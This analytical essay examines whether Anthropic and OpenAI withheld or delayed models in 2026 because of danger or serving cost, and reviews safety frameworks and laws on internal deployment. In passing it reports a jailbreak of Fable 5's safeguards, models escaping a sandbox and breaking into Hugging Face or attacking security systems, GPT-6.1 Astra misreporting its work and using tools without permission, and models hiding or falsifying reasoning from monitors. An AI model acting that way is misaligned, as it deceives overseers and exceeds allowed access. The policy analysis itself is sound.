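The safeguards match Anthropic's April plan to block malicious and high-risk cyber requests on general-release models. In June Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in tests where no one tried to evade them. It had also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that would reliably defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one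 in a short period of testing.

Anthropic admitted that the filters were too broad. They sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker Opus 4.8, because the company wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. Dianne Penn told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was still working to reduce mistaken blocks. If the safeguards had been ready for weeks while the company waited for chips, it would have had time to narrow them. That the filters were still too broad suggests they were among the last things Anthropic finished.

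That inference isn't certain. Anthropic had just filed confidential papers for a possible share sale, and rivals were catching up, so it might have rushed out a model with rough filters as soon as it had enough chips. But it would have been odd to add filters that annoyed paying customers if danger had never been a reason for holding the model back.

The price is harder to interpret. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost 60% less per token than Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Preview or somewhat stronger, and let Preview's users switch to the new model. But because Mythos 5 was a different model, the price cut doesn't measure how much cheaper Preview had become to run. Mythos 5 may have needed less computing, Anthropic may have had better chips for it, or Anthropic may have accepted a lower margin to attract more customers. Preview's price may also have been unusually high,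 since participants were using free credits and couldn't spend less by using the model for other work.

Still, Anthropic was now willing to sell a Mythos-class model at this price to anyone with an API account. If the new price covered its costs, the efficiency problem in the draft had largely gone away by June. Penn told Axios that Fable 5 could cost less per task than the Opus models, although its price per token was twice as high.

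Capacity was still a problem, and Anthropic openly said so. It handled the shortage very differently from the danger:

| | Limits because of capacity | Limits because of danger |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic restricted | Fable 5 on subscription plans | Help with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation |
| Who could get around the limit | Anyone who paid for their use | Only approved organisations |
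| What would end the limit | Enough capacity | Better classifiers or approval through a trusted-access programme |

The capacity limit applied only to subscribers, whose free use of Fable 5 was due to end after 22 June. A US government order interrupted access to both models within days, so this schedule is better evidence of the demand Anthropic expected than of actual demand.

This arrangement gives a good idea of what Anthropic would have done in April if chips had been its only problem. It could have sold Preview to API customers at $25 and $125 and left subscribers out. It chose that kind of rationing in June for a model it considered safe enough for the public, but in April it refused ordinary API customers altogether. The April shortage may have been worse, especially if Anthropic had few suitable racks. But unless the shortage kept Anthropic from running even a small paid service,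 something other than chips must explain the difference.

### Which explanation fits

The answer depends on how customers pay, because a high price per token can cover the cost of running the model and limit demand, while a flat subscription fee can't. The table applies the four cases separately to token pricing and subscriptions from April to June.

| Case | Sales by the token | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
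| Cost alone | Unlikely: Anthropic restricted users and uses, whatever they would pay | Unlikely: Anthropic's misuse worries applied to subscribers too |
| Safety alone | Most likely | Unlikely: Anthropic limited even the safeguarded model in June |
| Either sufficient | Possible if Preview was extremely costly or suitable racks were very scarce | Most likely |
| Both needed | Possible | Unlikely: a harmless Preview would still have strained capacity |

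Anthropic's safety explanation could therefore be true without affecting whether subscribers got the model in April, because even a harmless Preview would probably have stayed off their plans or appeared on them only briefly. Anthropic probably did withhold it from API customers because of the danger. Amodei's statement that releasing Mythos would have helped commercially supports this, as does the calculation that Preview could have earned more than Opus from the same computing power.

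It is harder to rule out that Anthropic needed both reasons to hold the model back from API customers. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, so the company was free to weigh the danger against what it would gain from a release. If Preview had been cheap to serve and Anthropic had had plenty of chips, the gain would have been larger, and the company might have released the model earlier with weaker filters. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 makes that more than a remote possibility. Anthropic's April plan to block dangerous requests on general-release models is evidence against it, but the plan doesn't show how long the company would have waited if it had had much more to gain from a release.

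Anthropic hasn't disclosed what Preview cost to run on the chips it had in April, or how many racks could serve it at a reasonable speed. Knowing both would narrow the possibilities. If a small paid service was practical then, as the estimates suggest, cost alone wouldn't have kept Preview from API customers, which rules out "either sufficient" for them. If there weren't enough racks even for that, Anthropic couldn't have sold even a harmless Preview, and some of the nine weeks Amodei counts as a sacrifice would have passed without a public release anyway.

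## Models held back in 2026 after safety tests or government orders

Three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went on sale, a US government order led Anthropic to switch both off. By the end of September, OpenAI had limited one new family of models, delayed another model and cancelled a third. Nobody gave serving cost as a reason for any of these decisions. But OpenAI had left running costs out of its 2024 account of GPT-3, so cost may still have played a part. Prices and statements about capacity provide a rough check.

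| Model | Who decided | How long the hold lasted | What ended it | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July | A new classifier and promises to the government | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | 12 to 26 June for some US organisations, longer for others | Government approval | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June to 9 July | Government approval | $5 / $30 |
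| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Some weeks, until 3 September | New safeguards | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | For good | Nothing; GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead on 17 November | None |

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the two models, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company complied by suspending access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

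The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic checked the report and found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

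Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it wasn't alone in its view. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a security expert, had read an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. The order may therefore have been made for safety reasons but done little to improve safety.

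To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future releases and report malicious activity.

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it returned first, to American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies that the government had approved. That sequence makes sense if officials cared about who was using the models. Serving cost can't explain it, since the two are the same model at the same price. Officials had worried in the spring about Anthropic's capacity to serve the government, but neither Anthropic nor O'Brien mentions capacity in describing the June order.

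The suspension probably cost Anthropic money even though it was short of chips. Nesov estimates that Anthropic earned about $9 per dollar of computing from Mythos 5 and $6 from Opus 4.8, so it would have earned about a third less from any chips it moved back to Opus. Some customers may also have left for rivals.

Cost affected how Fable 5 came back. Subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July, and after that they had to buy usage credits. Noqta reported that Anthropic said demand exceeded its computing capacity. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans, again for up to half of their limits, while subscribers on cheaper plans still needed credits.

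Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale on 9 July. He wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up the chips. If he is right, the shortage was partly a result of how Anthropic chose to divide its chips, and it changed that division once subscribers could switch to a competing model.

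Anthropic has kept its restrictions on dangerous uses despite competition. It still sells the same model in a guarded and a less guarded version. The guarded version, Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same prices for the less guarded version, which only vetted organisations can buy.

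### GPT-5.6: the cheap models had to wait too

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and offered it to about 20 customers. O'Brien writes that the Trump administration had approved those customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a milder account, saying that OpenAI had shared the participants' names with the government and was limiting the preview at the government's request.

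OpenAI was formally free to refuse. An executive order from earlier that month had set up a voluntary system that let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its release, and officials were still designing it. But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

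OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying that tests couldn't capture every way people might use Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. It judged that Sol didn't reach the "critical" level of hacking skill in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety policy. It had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, counted in A100s, an older Nvidia chip, on automated attempts to break the safeguards. At $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

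Caution alone probably wouldn't have led OpenAI to limit the model to a list of 20 customers. In the same announcement, it objected that this kind of government process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it. OpenAI seems to have been ready to sell the model more widely, with its safeguards, before it had permission.

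The preview also restricted two smaller models, Terra and Luna, which provide the best test of whether cost mattered. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, at half the price. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. If Terra's lower price reflected a lower running cost, moving customers from GPT-5.5 to Terra would have freed chips. A company trying to save computing power would have released Terra and Luna first.

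Danger doesn't explain the limits on those two models well either, since Terra was not a big advance over a model already on sale. The government's request explains them better because it applied to the whole series.

OpenAI mentioned a capacity shortage only once, for a version of Sol that runs on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second. It limited that version to selected customers while it added capacity. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the ordinary version cost to run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* shows that the company later cut the price to $4 and $20, but it called this a promotion, so the lower price isn't firm evidence of lower costs.

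### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI slowed its next large model, Astra, on its own initiative. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company's framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from their sandbox during a test and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Axios reported.

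The pause affected OpenAI's research as well as its customers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

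An economic motive is unlikely because OpenAI restricted its own staff as well as its customers. A company that wants scarce chips for research keeps the model from customers but lets its staff use it. OpenAI could have reduced its losses by using the idle training chips to serve customers, but it didn't need to declare its new model dangerous to do that.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public for that reason, but its staff kept using the model widely. Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's example in August, saying its safeguards already prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic's safeguards may have been better than OpenAI's, or the company may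 have been less willing to pause.

OpenAI was more worried about Astra's abilities when the hold ended than when it began. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model did reach the critical level. It was willing to release Astra because it now trusted the safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to defeat those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

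OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to get it within days.

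OpenAI never said exactly how long it had delayed the release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the delay was "a certain number of weeks", due partly to the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and partly to the extra safety work.

GPT-6 Astra was expensive, but there is little sign that OpenAI lacked the chips to serve it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that subscribers could use the model within their existing allowances, which Anthropic offered for only two weeks when it launched Fable 5. OpenAI also claims that Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models, despite its higher token price. But in Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results could differ because the tasks did, and neither figure measures what Astra cost OpenAI to run.

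One cost resulted directly from the danger the models posed. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to check what its most capable models do during training and testing, and it estimates that these checks add about 20% to the computing needed for the work they monitor. OpenAI applies similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra, but *Path to Astra* gives no figure for its cost.

A model's danger can therefore raise the cost of serving it, a link missing from the simple diagram of size, danger and cost. If monitoring ever made a model too expensive to sell, the company could truthfully say it had held the model back because of cost, even though a harmless model of the same size would have been cheap enough to sell.

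### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before its launch

Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*Wall Street Journal*, 28 September) that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

But GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in two ways, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

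Cancelling a planned launch is stronger evidence of restraint than never scheduling one. Before a company sets a launch date, it has to decide how many chips to give the model and what price would make it worth selling. It will usually drop a model that costs too much to serve at that stage. The final safety results arrive in the last few weeks before launch, when serving costs seldom jump, so those results are the more likely cause of a late cancellation. A model with no launch date may be too expensive to sell, useful only for training smaller models, or an experiment that nobody intended to sell.

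An abandoned plan is not always evidence of caution. Anthropic did not release Claude 3.5 Opus as planned, nor did Meta release Llama 4 Behemoth, and neither company gave a safety reason. But those plans were less firm and made further in advance than OpenAI's plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta announced Behemoth before it knew how good the finished model would be, whereas OpenAI already knew what Astra could do and was about to sell it.

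There is no public information about what GPT-6.1 Astra cost to run, but OpenAI sold the versions before and after it. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40, and that OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and the API on the same day. Unless GPT-6.1 Astra was much larger than both, OpenAI could probably have afforded to serve it.

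OpenAI may still have had an economic reason to wait for the next version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much.

Lower prices can't account for all of that saving. OpenAI had cut the prices of input and output by 20% and the price of stored text by 60%. Even if a task used only stored text, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to use at least a sixth fewer tokens to bring the cost below a third. If the task used only output, it would have had to use nearly 60% fewer. OpenAI told the *Journal* in September that it expected its next models to be more capable still. If it also expected them to be this much more efficient, skipping a version would have been easier.

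OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem. In the seven weeks between the cancellation and GPT-6.2 Astra's release, it could use the same chips to sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue that the new version would have brought in. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, since business customers need to know what it has done. The cancellation is good evidence that the test results stopped the launch, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a flawed model that was far ahead of everything else on sale.

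### Models without a release date

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in August that politics had become a new limit on AI progress. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* (roughly, "The stronger the models, the less Anthropic and OpenAI dare to release them"), he said releases were clearly slowing down. He said OpenAI's next model was late and Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February but still hadn't released it. In his view, companies had fitted their models with overly aggressive classifiers to reassure regulators, making them much less useful.

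Patel's claim is somewhat credible because his firm had attributed the absence of Claude 3.5 Opus to serving cost, so he doesn't habitually give political explanations. The June order also supports his claim, because it led Anthropic to add a classifier that blocked more harmless requests, in response to a technique that Anthropic and Stamos didn't consider a special threat.

But he was at most half right about OpenAI. When the article appeared on 19 August, OpenAI had already announced that it was slowing Astra because of its own test results, and it released the model two weeks later. Heavy safeguards can also speed up a release, as Fable 5's broad filters did in June. Wallstreetcn gives no size, price or running cost for Metis, so we can't tell whether politics, danger or a shortage of chips kept Anthropic from releasing it.

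The same problem arises with the models behind the mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mills (2026) says in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell.

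Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models.

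Neither company mentioned serving cost in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The employees were describing what they feared, and they may know more about test results than about chip budgets. Nobody has published the size of these models, their speed or how much computing a proof required. A company can afford to spend heavily on one famous problem with a model that would be too expensive to run as an everyday product. But some employees told Mills they were afraid that executives would put profit before safety, so they evidently thought the models could be sold at a profit.

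One proposal is to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies that build them. The AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had expected much the same outcome, but mostly for economic reasons: competitive advantage and limited computing power. Mills also describes a version in which outsiders could use the models only through the companies' own products for business, science and mathematics. Big Technology had argued that this could be the most profitable choice for a company with a narrow lead.

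Restricting a model to internal use also makes little sense if nobody can control it. The restriction prevents outsiders from misusing the model, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the point to Mills, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that mainly feared its model's own behaviour would also limit what its staff could do with it, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. If a company withholds such a model from customers but lets its researchers use it freely, the model's value to its own research becomes a more likely reason.

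## What safety frameworks and laws record about unreleased models

When a company keeps a model for its own staff, the public learns about it mainly from documents that the company's safety framework or the law requires. Those documents could help outsiders tell whether the company withheld the model because of danger or cost, but only if companies had to give their reasons. At present, companies mostly have to justify going ahead with a model, not withholding one.

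### What triggers an assessment

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic judges to add significantly to the risk of sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, or to the risk that AI dramatically speeds up AI research by doing the work. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis in the cases shown in the table.

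OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with "high" abilities needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "critical" abilities needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Risk Reports explain decisions to continue development | Safeguards for a model at the critical level |
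| Internal use | Analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model adds significantly to either risk | Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use, if its hacking skills are high |
| Release | Analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Safeguards for a model at the high level |
| Where cost comes in | The threshold for automating AI research; details that outside reviewers must keep secret | What an attack would have cost with older tools |

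Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its safety framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If OpenAI makes the September proposal binding, it will have to assess even a model that is too expensive to sell, because the requirement won't depend on plans to release it.

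Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in its Risk Reports why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, but doesn't require it to explain why it hasn't released a model.

### A danger threshold that depends on running costs

Under Anthropic's policy, AI crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Suppose the research staff cost $1 billion a year and a model could do all their work for $8 billion. The model wouldn't cross the threshold, but it would if new hardware halved its running cost to $4 billion, even with no change in its abilities.

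The cost condition makes some sense, because a company can't run many copies of a model that costs eight times as much as its staff. But costs can fall quickly. If they fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the price of that ability would drop from $8 billion to $5 billion in a little over two months. Under Anthropic's second test, which has no cost condition, a model crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause.

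A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy. If the public version of any Risk Report on that model leaves out information needed to judge the risk, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report. The cost of serving a model can therefore affect whether outsiders examine it, as well as whether customers can buy it.

OpenAI defines its critical level for AI self-improvement by results. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The definition doesn't mention what the agent costs to run.

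### Mythos Preview: a hold the policy didn't require

Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was separate from its safety policy. The decision was separate because the policy has no threshold for hacking, which was Anthropic's main stated reason for the restriction. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems and one concerns automated research.

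Anthropic assessed Preview under the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was quite uncertain about this.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* contrasted two interpretations of the system card's statement. The critical one is that the policy had failed to control the release. The other is that Preview posed a specific danger that called for a limited release, but not the broader danger of an overly powerful general intelligence. The second fits the thresholds better. Either way, the hold is evidence about Anthropic's judgement, but not about whether it follows its policy when doing so is expensive.

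Five days before announcing Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its policy left it free to pause development in circumstances the policy didn't cover. The policy's first version, from 2023, required a pause if adequate protections weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The current policy contains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead.

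### Two ways to misread a hold

The first error is to treat economic withholding as restraint. Suppose a company has trained ten models that its framework forbade it to release, and it released none of them. A simple way to estimate whether it will comply next time is Laplace's rule of succession:

```
probability of complying next time  =  (times it complied + 1) / (times tested + 2)
```

Suppose a company's safety framework required it to hold back ten models, and it held back all ten. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it will comply the next time at 11/12, or 92%. But if the company would have held back eight of the models anyway because they cost too much to serve, only two decisions tested whether it would follow the framework. Two out of two gives 3/4, or 75%. The rule assumes that all the cases are alike and that, before any evidence, every rate of compliance is equally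 likely. Real cases differ, but the example shows how counting models the company would have held back anyway can inflate its record of compliance.

The company's position also changes when serving gets cheaper. One delivery of server racks could make all eight expensive models profitable at once. To keep withholding the models, its executives would have to turn down that revenue for the first time, relying on a framework that had stopped only two releases. Until then, the company's behaviour would not contradict the flattering estimate, so the error is hard to notice.

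Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead could mislead observers in the same way. If the company had a highly capable model but no chips to run it on for customers, it would lose almost no revenue by waiting, yet it would appear to be keeping its promise.

The second error is to dismiss a safety hold as an economic decision. A sceptic who rejects the two real tests along with the other eight has no evidence left, and the rule gives 50%. Someone who put OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra down to running costs would expect OpenAI to release an equally flawed model once it had more chips, and would have no reason to ask which test results had stopped the launch. Companies also have less reason to hold back a dangerous model if nobody will believe that safety was the reason.

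### Why a model kept inside gets less scrutiny

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines the risk that Mythos Preview itself might act harmfully. Staff used the model for coding, producing data, training models and security work. Anthropic considered six ways the model might cause harm, including undermining safety research, hiding flaws in code and copying itself outside the company.

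Anthropic left dangers that depended on outside use out of its assessment of Preview, because it hadn't made the model generally available. That was reasonable, but holding a model back narrows the assessment whatever the reason for doing so. If a company holds a model back because of the cost of serving it, and that cost suddenly falls, the company will have to assess the dangers of outside use just when it is most eager to start selling.

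The timing rules also give the company a lot of discretion. The policy then in force gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determined that an internal model posed significant additional risks, but set no deadline for making that determination. Anthropic published its analysis of Preview 42 days after staff began using an early version. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an online post, concludes that it is unclear whether Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline.

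The post makes a stronger case that Anthropic broke a different rule, which required an analysis when it publicly deployed a much more capable model. Some launch partners had used Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and the policy didn't define public deployment. Anthropic has since reworded both rules, but the 30-day period still starts when Anthropic itself makes the determination.

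If Anthropic had kept Preview entirely internal because it was expensive, the rule on public deployment wouldn't have applied. Publication would have depended on whether Anthropic considered the added risk significant. It described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could be read as significant or not.

Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research in 2025, warned that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They worried most that AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals would do a company's research, and that a company would gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside the company noticed.

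They recommended that companies test for such scheming before internal use, limit which employees can use the strongest systems, and set up an oversight board and a team to enforce the rules. They also recommended that companies prepare a system card before internal deployment, share critical information with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, and plan for emergencies with them. A company following this advice would have to examine an expensive model before its researchers could use it, even if the company never meant to sell it.

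*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, from January 2026, explains why the internal version of a model may need more scrutiny than the one on sale. Companies often give staff versions that comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. The paper finds three gaps in American and European rules:

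- Unclear scope: a company may be able to call everyday use of a model "research" and so avoid duties that apply to deployment.
- Fixed checkpoints: a company can keep training an internal model and connecting it to new tools, so an assessment from January may not describe the model in March.
- Missing information: regulators can't tell which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

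The third gap can stop a regulator from acting. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request a company's code and model weights. But the department would first have to know which company to ask, and it would have no sign of a model that a company keeps internal.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers have started to cover internal use. The table follows the account in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

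| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must write a detailed report on a model | Before making a new model available to a third party | Same | When placing a model on the market |
| Duties for internal use | Review risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside; send confidential summaries every quarter | Same | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life |
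| What prompts a new assessment | The company's own criteria | The company's own criteria | More computing for training or use, or new tools, if the company considers the change material |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Duty applies throughout a model's life |

Both state laws apply these internal duties to large developers. Neither defines "extensively", which could refer to how many staff use a model, how much computing it uses or how much the company relies on the results. A company that runs an expensive model only for its best researchers might argue that this use isn't extensive, although those researchers may be designing the model's successor.

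The duty to file quarterly summaries is the most useful one for tracking unreleased models, because it doesn't depend on a launch. But regulators don't get the underlying test data, and neither law gives them a way to check what the company writes. California protects employees who report dangers, while New York requires large developers to register every two years. Officials can learn from the registrations which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.

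The Paypers (2026) reports that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If the audits cover internal models, they could provide some of the checking that the other two laws lack.

The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use too, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested where the boundaries lie. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, regulators are likely to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures for a model used only internally.

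The European code lists an increase in inference computing as a possible reason to update a model's report, because running a model for longer can make it more dangerous. If cheaper chips let a company give an internal model ten times as much computing per task, the company would at least have to consider whether its old assessment still held, but it would make that decision itself.

None of the duties in the table requires a company to explain why it hasn't released a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework showing how its practices match the California law and the European code. A company can satisfy those rules without saying whether it withheld a model because of cost or danger.

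### What companies could disclose

The simplest addition to these records would be the company's reason for holding back a model. A general statement that mentioned both safety and capacity would be true of many models, so readers would learn little from it. It would be better to ask whether the company would release the model if it had plenty of chips, and whether it would if the model were harmless. Executives may not know the answers, and they could give whichever answers looked best, but having an answer on file would make a later reversal easier to spot.

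The duty would need limits, because companies train many models that they don't intend to sell. It could apply only to models that are significantly more capable than any the company sells and that staff have used for more than, say, 30 days.

Companies could also disclose the share of computing that goes to internal use. Figures for each model would be more useful than a company-wide figure, which wouldn't explain why one model was held back. If staff accounted for 95% of a restricted model's use, regulators would know that the main risks lay inside the company, but not why it was holding the model back.

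Regulators could also use the amount of computing to decide when a model must be assessed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests that a company should have to comply with the rules once the total computing it uses to run a model passes a set limit. Such a limit would be harder to evade than a definition of "extensive" use, although computing doesn't directly measure danger.

How soon a company reached the limit would depend heavily on the model and how it was used. Suppose the limit were 10^25 operations, an arbitrary figure for this example, and staff used 100 billion tokens a day. Claude Mythos 5 needs about 2.6 trillion operations per token, going by Nesov's guess about its size, so the company would reach the limit in 38 days. If 88% of those tokens were stored text that the model didn't have to process again, it would take almost 11 months. A smaller model with the same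 abilities would take longer still. This trigger would therefore catch expensive models first, which are the ones a company is most likely to keep internal for economic reasons.

The most useful disclosure would be the condition for releasing a withheld model, because outsiders could check it later. A company might write that it will release a model when it has 40 more racks, when its classifiers pass a named test, or when both have happened. If the racks arrived and the company released the model before its classifiers passed the test, outsiders would know which condition had mattered. Anthropic came close to disclosing this with Mythos, but its efficiency condition became known only through a leak.

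### The commercial-secrecy objection

Companies have good reasons to object to disclosing some of this. A rival that knew what a model cost to serve could estimate its size and design, or work out how far to cut its own prices. Customers could demand discounts, and chip suppliers could charge more if they knew how badly a company needed server racks. Even a confidential report to a regulator might leak or become public through a records request.

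Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers will see Risk Reports with few or no redactions. They may publish their criticisms, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A reviewer could therefore probably write, without giving any numbers, that a shortage of chips would have prevented a general release anyway. But the policy doesn't include that question in the review, and it requires a full outside review only in limited circumstances.

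*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators have found ways to check confidential information without publishing it. Doing the same for AI would take secure facilities and staff who understand the technology. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies access to energy and better security in exchange for information about internal systems. This offer would appeal most to a company short of computing capacity.

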